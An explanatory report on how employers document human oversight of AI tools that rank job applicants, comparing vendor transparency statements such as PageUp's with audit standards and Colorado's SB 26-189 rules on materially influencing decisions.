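# Duties to document human oversight of AI in employment, and vendor transparency statements as evidence of compliance

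## What human oversight means and which documents record it

Human oversight of AI in employment means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct, override or stop the software employers use to sort, score or rank job applicants and workers. Several places, including Colorado and the European Union, have passed laws that call for such oversight and some record of it, though some of the duties have not yet taken effect. Most of the difficulty in the subject arises because much of the available paperwork comes from the companies that sell the software, while the people who must oversee it work for the employer.

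*Artificial intelligence and labour market matching*, an OECD paper, covers software that writes job descriptions, finds candidates, analyses CVs, schedules interviews, draws up shortlists, and analyses faces and voices during interviews. Employers use related software on existing employees, for instance to score performance or allocate shifts. A tool that ranks applicants raises far more questions about oversight than one that schedules interviews, because a low rank can end an application.

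Few employers build their own tools for ranking job applicants. A vendor chooses the underlying model, tests it and designs the screen that the recruiter sees. The employer writes the job description, decides how far down the ranking to read, and sends the rejections. (The EU's AI Act calls the vendor a "provider" and Colorado's law calls it a "developer"; both call the employer a "deployer".) The vendor may change the product while the employer is using it. The vendor's servers may log every click, but the vendor does not normally know why a recruiter rejected an applicant.

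### An employer with 400 applications

Suppose an employer advertises a job and receives 400 applications. Its recruitment software compares each CV with the job description and places the applicant in one of five bands, from the best match to the worst. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a real product that works this way, with five outcomes from "Excellent Match" to "Not a Match". In the hypothetical case, 60 applicants land in the top two bands, and a recruiter reads their files and picks people to interview. Nobody opens the other 340 files, and all 340 applicants are rejected, although the hypothetical vendor has published a statement that a human makes every decision.

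At five minutes a file, a recruiter needs five hours to read 60 files and more than 33 hours to read all 400, and the employer bought the tool to save that time. Neither the vendor nor the recruiter is obviously lying, since the vendor can point out that its software only attaches a label, and the recruiter did choose whom to interview. Still, 85 per cent of the applicants lost their chance of an interview without a person looking at their applications.

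### Supervising a system and reviewing a case

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and its output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the job and train the person who does it. A recruiter who happens to notice an odd score is therefore not yet an overseer.

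The same paper gives a hiring example that distinguishes oversight of single outputs from oversight of the whole system. Applicants record video answers, software transcribes them, and an evaluation module trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants gives each person a fit score from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, so a good candidate can score badly for reasons unrelated to the job. A hiring manager checks audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant and may ignore the score. A technician monitors aggregate figures, such as shifts in the scores of different groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

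Neither activity can replace the other. The hiring manager may catch one mangled transcript but will struggle to see that a whole group scores slightly low across hundreds of interviews. The technician can see that pattern but cannot tell whether a particular applicant deserved an interview. Gaube and colleagues also list the risk that, with many applicants and little time, the people who check individual cases may never discover that the tool was unsuitable for some applicants. This risk applies directly to the 400 applications.

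Most people who read that a human makes the decision probably imagine someone reviewing the particular case. Such a review is meaningful only if the reviewer is trained, has authority to change the result, and does not simply accept the tool's output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, adopts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The overseer needs a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Formal authority alone does not meet these conditions. The EDPS recounts that Poland's public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had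 authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a "gate" if no decision can then be made, and a "switch" if a decision is made anyway but the person could have stopped or changed it. The answer depends on the process examined. The recruiter with 400 applications is a gate for invitations to interview, since nobody reaches an interview unless the recruiter acts, but at most a switch for the 340 rejections, which follow by default.

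Suppose the employer now requires the recruiter to click once to reject all 340 together. On Baum and Laux's definition, even a routine click makes the recruiter a gate again, and the vendor's sentence about human decisions becomes literally true, although nobody has read any more files. Baum and Laux conclude that rubber-stamping every output does not make a person an overseer. They also reserve "oversight" for a switch who has the preparation and capacity to intervene, but one can accept their warning about rubber-stamping without accepting that restriction.

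A person chose to open only the top two bands, so the employer could argue that a person decided about the 340. But that person decided only on a cut-off, and the software's banding determined which people fell below it. The EDPS considers it a mistake to believe that human supervision by itself means no automated decision has taken place, since a person who accepts an output because a machine produced it has added nothing to it. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence points against it, can examine how often reviewers do this. The problem with the 340 is more basic, because no reviewer looked at them.

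### Five documents that are easy to confuse

Several documents describe or record these arrangements. Their function is easier to judge from who wrote them, for whom, and what the writer could know than from their titles. The recruitment software company Tellent publishes an "AI Transparency & Use Statement" (Tellent's *AI Statement* (2026)), its competitor Skeeled an *AI Transparency Notice*, and the payroll and HR company ADP a set of questions and answers, *Profile Relevance FAQ's* (2026). All three are written for employers who use the companies' products. The *DEWR AI Transparency Statement* has nearly the same title as PageUp's, but in it Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations describes its own use of AI.

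| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency statement | Vendor | Employers who use or may buy the tool; often the public | What the vendor claims about the tool, its limits and the intended role of humans |
| Instructions for use | Vendor | The employer's staff who operate and oversee the tool | What the employer had in hand to operate and oversee the tool properly |
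| Technical documentation | Vendor | Regulators; the vendor does not normally publish it | How the vendor designed and tested the tool, and what means of oversight it built in |
| Notice to applicants | Employer | Applicants and workers | What the employer told people about its use of the tool |
| Review record | Employer | The employer's managers and auditors; regulators and courts in a dispute | Who reviewed a decision, when, on what evidence, with what result and why |

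Transparency statements tend to be general. Skeeled says its notice describes its overall approach and technology, with annexes for particular features, and assures readers that hiring decisions "remain fully human driven". This may mean that the software has no function that rejects people on its own, which the vendor can vouch for. It may also mean that recruiters at client companies actually make their own decisions. The vendor can recommend that, but it is a claim about how people in other organisations behave.

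Instructions for use overlap with the vendor's transparency statement, and one web page may serve as both. The instructions should give a recruiter enough information to do the job. For the five-band tool, useful instructions would explain what the middle band means, how often a suitable applicant is placed there and when to open the lower bands. The test results behind that advice belong in the technical documentation, which the employer may never see. The employer could truthfully notify all 400 applicants that it uses an AI tool and still open only 60 of their files.

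That leaves the review record, the only one of the five that concerns what happened to a given applicant. The most concrete list of what to keep is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment aid for EU institutions that the regulator expressly does not offer as a formal compliance test. It includes:

- documented roles and escalation procedures, with the power to override written into the task description;
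- decision logs, with an entry and later analysis for every override;
- the frequency of overrides, and the rate at which reviewers agree with one another;
- a maximum workload for each reviewer's shift;
- regular audits of a sample of the logs, for example 10 per cent, covering positive and negative outcomes.

Foley & Lardner's *AI in Hiring*, a law firm's note to employers, likewise recommends keeping decision logs, model versions, validation studies and audit results, and warns that vendor assurances alone are insufficient. The worked hiring example from Gaube and colleagues gives little detail on documentation. Its overseers document their work by reporting to one another when they detect a problem, so a manager who looked carefully and found nothing would leave the same record as one who never looked.

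### Design evidence and operating evidence

Financial auditors have long dealt with this kind of problem. They use "control" for any step a company relies on to prevent or catch errors, such as a manager's review of the monthly accounts, and they assess a control's design and operation separately. Under *AS 2201*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, a control is effectively designed if it would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. To test whether it operates effectively, the auditor must determine whether it is running as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

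Software buyers know this distinction from SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. According to the audit firm Schellman, the auditor in a Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of an auditor who samples former employees and checks in the ticketing system that the company removed their access, which it may have failed to do despite an excellent written policy.

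A vendor's statement that humans make the decisions is modest evidence of design. Even a Type I report contains an auditor's opinion, whereas a transparency statement on its own is closer to the management assertion that the auditor starts from. In SOC 2 practice, safeguards that a vendor leaves to its customer are called "complementary user entity controls". Linford & Co's *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports* defines these as controls that the service company expects the customer to perform so that the criteria are met. Human review of the five bands fits that description well because the vendor assumes it in its design and only the employer can carry it out. According to the Journal of Accountancy, obtaining a good report from the vendor gives the customer useful information but does not relieve it of responsibility for the risk.

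The PCAOB ranks auditors' methods for testing whether a control operates, from weakest to strongest, as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, and adds that inquiry alone is not sufficient to support a conclusion that a control is effective. For the recruiter, that would mean asking whether they read the files, watching them do it, examining the review record, and having a colleague assess some of the same applicants afresh. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that proof of a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2019), auditors typically examine evidence of the steps the reviewer took to identify and investigate significant differences, and the conclusions the reviewer reached. The PCAOB alert also bars auditors from inferring that a control works because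 no errors have been found. Likewise, an employer that has had no complaints from its 340 rejected applicants should not treat this as evidence of review, since the applicants would not know if nobody had read their files.

The parallel with accounting is limited because the quality of a recruiter's judgement is much harder to verify than whether a former employee still has a password. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists (has the overseer had training, is there a stop button) with empirical tests, in which researchers measure whether overseers working with the system detect its errors and override them correctly. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one even if its oversight is poor. Empirical tests assess whether oversight works, but they require money and expertise that a small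 employer will find hard to provide, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another.

Even so, the employer with 400 applications could learn a good deal with little work. If its log holds 60 careful entries, each with a reason, and the recruiter disagreed with the tool in 12 of them, the log is respectable evidence of how oversight operated in those 60 reviews. But a recruiter who opens only the top two bands can find applicants the tool ranked too high, not those it ranked too low. To find those, someone has to read files from the lower bands. A random tenth of the remaining 340 applications would be 34 files, which would take just under three hours to read at five minutes each.

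## A vendor's transparency statement read closely: PageUp's AI Skills Matching

PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* covers a single feature of the company's recruitment software, AI Skills Matching, which sorts applicants into the five bands used in the example of the 400 applications. The statement is a short public page in PageUp's online help portal. PageUp offers it to customers as information about the product "and its limitations", and warns that it is not legal advice. The page first describes the technology, then covers appropriate uses, outside audits, and entries for Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union, California, Colorado, Illinois and New York City.

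The page has no date or version number. PageUp must have revised it fairly recently, because the Colorado entry refers to an act taking effect on 1 January 2027. Other entries look older, such as the one that presents California's October 2025 rules as new. PageUp promises to notify customers of material changes through the same portal, but an employer that wants to prove in 2028 what it knew in 2027 should save its own dated copy.

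### From a CV to one of five labels

The software uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read the job description and the CV. The model first identifies the skills the job requires and infers how important each one is. Recruiters can correct the skills and their weights before matching begins. When someone applies, the model extracts the skills in the CV and maps them onto the job's skills in one operation. It should count a skill only where the CV contains clear evidence of it. A fixed formula then converts the matches into a score, giving extra weight to the most important skills. The score determines whether the applicant is labelled an Excellent, Good, Potential or Poor Match, or Not a Match. The system also writes a short summary of how well the applicant's skills fit the job.

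PageUp puts some weight on this division of labour. It calls the model a "semantic extraction engine" that does not calculate the match, and describes the scoring logic as consistent and repeatable for all candidates. That is true of the formula. But the formula works on what the model found, and PageUp itself warns that language models are probabilistic and can produce variable results. Suppose a job has four skills with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and an applicant has all four. If the CV describes the most important skill in unusual words and the model misses it, the applicant gets 5 points out of 10 where 10 were due. The formula will repeat that result perfectly every time it receives the same faulty input. (The weights here are hypothetical, as PageUp publishes neither its own weights nor the scores that separate the bands.)

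The demand for explicit evidence probably stops the model from crediting people with skills they never mentioned, but it also seems likely to disadvantage applicants who write tersely. A nurse whose CV reads "ten years in intensive care" has many skills it does not state. Recruiters who knew this would look at the lower bands differently, but the statement does not warn them.

The option to correct the weights is the most concrete human control in the document, and employers could easily overlook it. Changing one weight may move dozens of the 400 applicants into a different band. An employer could record who checked the weights, when, and what they changed, which would take a few minutes per vacancy.

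### Proper use, and what "triage" means

PageUp advises customers not to use the evaluation as the "sole basis or most important factor" in a recruitment decision, and not to use it to overrule human decision-making. The wording follows New York City's rules on hiring tools. The Colorado entry sets a different threshold, warning customers not to treat the label as a "sole or determinative factor". If a recruiter gives the label 40 per cent of the weight, and the work history and cover letter 30 per cent each, the label is the most important factor, but the other two together can outweigh it. But a label with very little weight can determine the choice between two applicants who are otherwise equal.

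A more serious difficulty is that the product's purpose seems to conflict with PageUp's advice. PageUp says the feature helps recruiters to "triage applicant profiles" when they decide whether to move someone forward, and that correct use can make recruitment more efficient and reduce its cost. For the 340 applicants whose files nobody opened, the label was the only factor in the outcome, which is the use that PageUp advises against. The advice is coherent if triage means the order of reading, so that the recruiter starts with the best matches and eventually reads every file, but this would still take more than 33 hours. PageUp does not specify which meaning it intends. ADP, whose rival tool sorts applicants into four ratings, emphasises that the tool has no cut-off and that every application stays visible to the employer, but the employer may still leave some unopened.

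PageUp gives the software a larger role in its marketing. In a post on 10 June, PageUp (2026) wrote that whenever a recruiter uses Skills Matching, "an AI model is making a judgment call", and that this judgement influences who gets seen, shortlisted and hired. This can be consistent with the transparency statement, since deciding whether a CV demonstrates a skill is a judgement. But the post could be cited against an employer that argued that the label played a minor part. PageUp also assures hiring managers in the post that they can act on a shortlist with confidence that the ranking reflects "genuine fit", which comes close to inviting them to rely on the ranking.

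Customers may also be using other PageUp AI tools alongside Skills Matching. The post describes Skills Matching as part of Paige, PageUp's AI recruiting assistant, and PageUp launched both in September 2025, together with a tool for summarising CVs. The transparency statement covers neither Paige nor the summarising tool. A recruiter who checks a "Poor Match" label by reading an AI-written summary instead of the CV is using one AI output to check another, and an employer relying on the statement alone might not notice the problem.

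### What the document does for the vendor

The statement is meant to inform customers, and parts of it do that well. It also saves PageUp from answering the same questions from every prospective buyer. HireVue, which sells video interviews and scored assessments, says openly that it wrote its *AI Readiness Guide* because buyers increasingly demand structured documentation for AI councils and procurement questionnaires before they approve a tool.

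The best recent evidence on how such documents work comes from government purchasing. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed "FactSheets", a form with 23 open-ended questions that a coalition of US public agencies gives to AI vendors, and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Agencies wanted the forms for due diligence, risk assessment or compliance. Vendors often saw them as marketing or as a low-risk obligation, and their answers often lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that an agency needed to make a decision. The coalition mostly checked whether forms were complete and left each agency to check their accuracy. The products were for governments, and few were obviously related to hiring, but PageUp has much the same incentives because legal risk and competition discourage detail in a public document. Kuehnert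 and colleagues conclude that self-disclosure works better as the start of a conversation than as a standalone assessment. PageUp allows for such a conversation by letting customers request the audit reports behind its summary.

The statement also divides duties between PageUp and its customers. In the Illinois entry, customers who meet the legal definition of an employer are responsible for notifying candidates. In the Colorado entry, PageUp calls itself a "potential Developer" and its customers possible deployers, so it can supply documents without conceding that the act covers its product. Much of this allocation is fair, because only the employer deals with the applicants. The Future of Privacy Forum's voluntary code (FPF, 2026) places the primary responsibility for governing workplace AI on developers and deployers together. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement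 and Accountability Attribution* (2026) makes vendors and employers jointly responsible for training recruiters on a system's limitations and known bias patterns. It makes employers alone responsible for training recruiters on when to override the system and for logging which tools evaluated each application. PageUp's page offers little material for the joint training beyond warnings that outputs can vary and that the label reflects only skills.

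Finally, the statement lists inappropriate uses, which helps customers avoid misusing the tool and protects PageUp if they don't. If an employer rejects candidates in the bottom three bands without reading their applications, PageUp can reply that it advised against this, though courts may not accept that defence. Boolie.ai's *AI Transparency Statement* (2026), from another recruitment software company, goes further in the vendor's favour. It makes customers responsible for maintaining human oversight and says that it is informational and does not affect the contract. An employer that wants to be able to enforce a vendor's assurance would have to get it written into the contract.

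### Entries that do not fit together

PageUp's Australian entry lists remuneration and promotion among the decisions that the feature helps customers make. Its Colorado entry lists setting remuneration as an inappropriate use, along with performance management and termination. PageUp offers the Australian list to help customers align their privacy policies with a new law. An employer that copied the list into its policy would be stating that it uses the feature for remuneration decisions, which PageUp tells customers to avoid in the Colorado entry.

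The two entries address different legal questions. In a privacy policy, it may seem safer to list a decision that the tool might affect than to leave it out. Promotion may not conflict with the Colorado list, because an employee who applies for a better job inside the company also goes through recruitment. Pay is harder to explain. PageUp may have had starting salaries in mind, but setting those is still setting remuneration. Most likely, PageUp drafted the entries at different times for different laws, and nobody compared them.

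A more important conflict concerns personal data. The Australian entry lists names and current and former addresses among the information the feature may use. According to the Illinois entry, the feature does not process "geographic indicators such as zip codes", but an American address normally contains a zip code. The innocent explanation is that the model receives the whole CV and the formula scores only the skills, so the address enters the system without affecting the label. A sentence in the Colorado entry fits this explanation, since it denies only that demographic or biometric information is used to generate the evaluation. But "process" covers more than scoring, and PageUp does not mention removing addresses before the model reads a CV. ADP's notice is clearer, stating that its tool does not extract or use the applicant's name or address.

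Illinois prohibits employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes, so a customer there has good reason to ask PageUp whether it removes addresses or merely expects the model to ignore them. The Australian list also includes hobbies and educational history, either of which can suggest a person's sex, religion or ethnic background even without a name. Only testing can show whether such details change the label.

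HireVue's guide has a similar flaw. In the section for IT leaders, HireVue answers a question about whether candidate data trains its AI by saying that live customer data does not retrain the scoring models "in real time". Further down, it answers nearly the same question by saying that such data can be used to train future versions. Both answers can be true, but a buyer who read only the first would probably think, wrongly, that candidate data is never used for training. Such inconsistencies are not evidence of bad faith, but they do mean that an employer should not copy an entry for one jurisdiction without reading the others.

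### Warden AI's monthly audits

The strongest evidence attached to PageUp's statement comes from Warden AI, an outside firm that tests hiring software. PageUp pays it to run monthly bias audits by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. In June 2026, PageUp reported that Skills Matching was "clear" in every dimension. Warden AI's *SquarePeg AI Audit Report* (2026) describes the full method as applied to another company's tool, which scores applicants from 0 to 100.

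Warden runs profiles from its own dataset through a system and applies two tests, one of which compares groups. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the highest-scoring group. In the SquarePeg audit, 3,589 of 6,954 women (51.61 per cent) and 2,588 of 5,414 men (47.80 per cent) scored above the median, so the men's impact ratio was 0.93. Warden grades a ratio of at least 0.8 as "Clear", from 0.6 up to 0.8 as "Consider", and below 0.6 as "Concern". The lowest ratio in the report was 0.86, for white men compared with white women.

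The other test is done on individual profiles. Warden changes the details in a real profile that suggest sex or ethnicity, leaves the qualifications alone, and checks whether the system's result stays the same. A consistency score of 95 per cent or more counts as clear, and SquarePeg's lowest was 98.83 per cent, for Black women. A test like this directly addresses the concern about names and hobbies in PageUp's statement, and no assurance from the vendor could replace it. Monthly testing is also valuable because vendors change their models often.

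The choice of the median matters a good deal for an employer that interviews only a few people. Suppose 200 of the 400 applicants are men and 200 are women, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.00. But if the recruiter reads only the top two bands, and these contain 40 men and 20 women, the selection rates are 20 and 10 per cent and the ratio is 0.5, well into Warden's worst grade. An employer can detect this only by calculating the ratio for its own applicants at its own cut-off.

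ADP's figures raise the same issue at high selection rates. In ADP's internal test on more than 48,000 CVs, the selection rate was 83.4 per cent for men and 81.2 per cent for women, an impact ratio of 0.974. With the men's rate that high, the ratio would drop below 0.8 only if the women's rate fell below 66.7 per cent. The test result is reassuring for an employer that reads four-fifths of its applications, but much less so for one that reads 15 per cent.

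Warden tested SquarePeg on its own dataset because there was too little historical data. Its report states that it is not a formal certification or a finding of compliance, and that it does not represent the outcomes of any particular employer. The entry on Warden in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* likewise notes that results depend on the data and that some demographic groups have too little of it. PageUp (2026) was less careful in its press release of 15 June, which called the audit a "certification" in the headline and offered it as evidence that clients' hiring systems "operate fairly and compliantly". The release also named Colorado's earlier AI law, SB205, whereas the transparency statement cites the newer act. The statement claims less for the audit, and says only that the results may be relevant to claims or defences under California's rules.

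These audits do not cover age or disability, and they do not measure whether the labels are right. A tool that ranked people by the length of their CVs could pass both tests. The audits also do not involve a recruiter, so they contain no evidence about human oversight, although they appear in the same document as the advice on human decisions.

### What other vendors publish

Vendors disclosed far less in 2019. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) started from 322 recruitment companies, narrowed them to 18 that sold algorithmic assessments, and searched those companies' websites exhaustively that April. Fifteen of the 18 mentioned bias, adverse impact or legal compliance, but eight of those did little more than mention it. Thirteen of the 18 published nothing on whether they had validated their assessments, meaning checked that the results were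 related to doing the job. The study covered features, prediction targets, training data, validation and fairness, but not what vendors told the people who would review the scores.

HireVue, one of the 13, now discloses much more. Its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.69 between its interview scores and expert human ratings, in a study of 99,411 rated responses. At that correlation, the scores account for a little under half of the variation in the experts' ratings. That is respectable for this kind of measurement, though HireVue's description of the match as "highly similar" seems generous.

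HireVue also gives human reviewers more support than PageUp does. Its customers receive rating scales that describe five levels of performance, and training on what each assessment measures and how to read the results. HireVue recommends showing recruiters broad tiers and hiding the numeric scores, presumably so that they do not treat a 71 as better than a 69. The system flags responses with too little speech to score for human review, and recruiters use the same rating scales for applicants who opt out of AI scoring. One of HireVue's outside auditors recommended better records of customers' approvals, and HireVue says it then set up document trails for customers' approval of assessment models, a small example of a vendor keeping evidence of what a customer's staff did.

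Workday, a large HR software company, publishes a different sort of document, *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, which summarises an outside analysis of a tool that grades applicants from A to D. The data came from real applicants to Workday itself in the New York area between September 2025 and February 2026, for the five job profiles with the most applications. They are better evidence of how the tool performs in use than a test dataset would be, but they cover only one employer. Workday warns that results may differ elsewhere with configuration and human review, and that the page is not meant to satisfy any customer's legal obligations.

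Workday's tool also shows why version details matter. In August 2026, just over five months after the audited period ended, Workday (2026) released an update that uses a large language model to match basic qualifications and assign the final grade. Customers have to opt in, and after a full rollout, vacancies opened earlier continue to use the old method. An employer could therefore be using two grading systems under one product name, with the published audit covering only the older one. To know which system produced the grade a recruiter saw, the employer would have to record the version used for each vacancy.

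| Document | Advice for reviewers | Override rates | Date or version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageUp statement | Proper and improper uses; no guidance on reviewing a case | None | Neither |
| Boolie.ai statement | Check outputs against the source data | None | Updated 13 January 2026; no version number |
| ADP questions and answers | Treat the rating as one of many factors; validate skills in interviews | None | Updated 9 July 2026; names two of its models |
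| HireVue statement | Training, rating scales, recommended settings | None | 2025 edition |
| Workday audit summary | None | None | Testing completed 20 March 2026; no software version |

Some vendors may give customers more information in private. Workday's *Responsible AI Practices* refers to "AI fact sheets" that explain to customers what a feature's outputs mean. Grewal's *The AI transparency checklist*, published by the hiring software company Eightfold, recommends that vendors train customers and build clear points at which the software hands over to a person. These recommendations are general and do not describe any particular Eightfold product.

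Vendors could probably fill in some of the empty column for override rates. PageUp's software presumably records both the label and whether the applicant moved forward, so PageUp could count how often recruiters advance a "Poor Match" or turn down an "Excellent Match". Customer confidentiality may prevent it from publishing the rate, and a low rate could mean either that the labels are accurate or that recruiters simply follow them. Even so, a buyer would learn more from the rate than from another assurance that humans stay in control.

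### Disclosures with prescribed contents

PageUp chose what to put in its statement, but Australian government agencies must follow the Digital Transformation Agency's standard for AI transparency statements. The standard requires agencies to explain why they use AI, classify their uses, identify those that may significantly affect the public without a person intervening, and describe how they monitor the systems. They must update the statement at least once a year. The Australian Skills Quality Authority, which regulates training providers, sets out the domains in which it uses AI, mainly workplace productivity, and commits to publishing its statement annually. It also says that a human always reviews and validates AI outputs. Jobs and Skills Australia similarly promises in its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* to keep humans at the centre of its decisions.

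Such a statement has an advantage over PageUp's, even where the wording is similar, because the agency is describing its own staff and can check whether the claim is true. The standard also lets readers compare agencies. But it requires only a general description, so an agency can meet it without producing a record of any review.

Another Australian rule applies more directly to employers. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must include information in their privacy policies about automated decision-making that may significantly affect people's rights or interests. The duty extends to programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to such a decision, so it can still apply when a recruiter makes the final choice. PageUp accepts that Skills Matching may fall within the rule and lists the personal information and decisions involved. These lists come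 close to what the employer must disclose, but the employer still has to delete remuneration if it does not use the labels to set pay, and ask about the addresses.

Illinois and Ontario require even less on this subject. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois employers have had to notify candidates when they use AI in recruitment or hiring. The notice can be brief, and PageUp advises customers to follow the state's rulemaking on its timing and form. The same law also bans AI use that has a discriminatory effect, so notice alone is not enough to comply. In Ontario, since the same date, employers with 25 or more employees must disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. One sentence is enough, and the employer can write it without the vendor's help. Employers must also keep a copy of the advertisement for three years after taking it down.

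## Colorado: vendor instructions and records of each human review

Colorado's new law on AI in hiring, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, divides the paperwork between vendors and employers. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The act regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and generates an output, such as a ranking or score, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. It protects employees, applicants who live in Colorado, and anyone else whom a business in Colorado evaluates for an opportunity in the state. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), small employers and non-profits are not exempt.

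The act replaced a 2024 law that, as Byte Back (2026) explains, put a duty of reasonable care on vendors and users of "high-risk" AI systems. Davis Polk reports that the governor signed the act on 14 May 2026 and that it omits this duty, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

The new act does not require a person to make or check hiring decisions in advance. An employer owes a rejected applicant a human review only if the applicant asks for one, and only as far as is commercially reasonable. A vendor's assurance that humans make every decision therefore describes something the act does not require. What those humans did is still important because it helps determine whether the act covers the tool.

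### How much influence is enough

The act applies to a tool that "materially influences" a decision. The tool's output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by constraining, ranking, scoring or classifying. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count, nor do tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for a human reader. PageUp's separate tool for summarising CVs may qualify for that last exclusion, but Skills Matching attaches a label to each applicant, which is the kind of classification the act describes.

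CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, complained that this threshold is much lower than California's, which requires the technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. It is also lower than the threshold in PageUp's advice not to treat the label as a "sole or determinative factor", so a customer could follow that advice and still be covered. If a recruiter gives the label a fifth of the weight, for example, it is not the sole factor and usually not the determinative one, but that weight is not trivial and will sometimes change the result.

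### The presumption of influence

The act leaves Colorado's Attorney General to clarify the scope test through rules, including rules that presume influence in certain situations. Such a presumption relieves the state of having to prove that a score affected a decision and requires the employer to produce evidence that it did not.

The department published its first draft on 11 August 2026. According to Seyfarth, it offered two possible standards, both with a presumption that employers could rebut, and asked the public to choose between them. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warned that the choice would decide whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. An interim draft followed on 6 October. It adopted the second standard and presumed influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was "consistent with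 the outcome" of the decision. Crenshaw (2026), commenting for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the choice of standard but attacked the presumption.

The Chamber objected that a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds, so the presumption "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a recruiter sees the tool's yes-or-no label for each applicant but ignores it, and the recruiter and the tool are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on 82 per cent of applicants. If the tool improves until it is right 99 per cent of the time, they will agree on about 89 per cent. The presumption would apply to more decisions as the tool improved, even though the tool still had no influence on the recruiter.

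But a recruiter who copies the label also agrees with it, and an outsider who sees only the results cannot tell that recruiter from one who reached the same judgment independently. The employer can, if it kept a record of what the recruiter read. The Chamber was right that agreement is poor evidence of influence, but it still seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the employer, because only the employer can create the evidence. This is especially so because the presumption determines only whether the act covers the decision, not whether anyone discriminated.

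The Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter on recruitment, quotes the main provisions and describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. An output is now presumed to materially influence a hiring decision if it gives "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision-making process. The presumption no longer seems to require that the decision agree with the output, though an employer can now cite a decision that went against the output as evidence to rebut the presumption.

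The other evidence Staney lists is about the person who made the decision. The employer can show that this person independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, had reasonable time to do so, and had the necessary authority and expertise. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list cannot.

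This answers the Chamber's objection only in part. The presumption now covers everyone who looks at a score, including reviewers who reject it, so it no longer singles out those who agree. A recruiter with a very accurate tool will still have fewer disagreements to show than one with a poor tool. That recruiter would have to rely on other evidence, and a log of the files read, with times and reasons, should be enough.

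The employer has no evidence to rebut the presumption for the 340 applicants whose files nobody opened. The act applies directly, without any presumption, to an output that constrains which applicants an employer considers. The employer would therefore have a poor argument if it said that nobody "reviewed" these applicants' labels because the recruiter had set the software to display only the top two bands. The interim draft also let employers rebut the presumption with consistently applied hard cut-offs. A requirement that every nurse hold a licence would seem to qualify, but a rule that recruiters read only the top two bands does not, because the AI's output determines who meets it.

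### Pressure from both sides

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* had promised a revised draft by 23 September, but the interim draft is dated 6 October, 20 days before the hearing. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries objected at the hearing to the tight timetable and to possible conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw had asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations. The department's cover letter offered only a statement that enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement is not binding.

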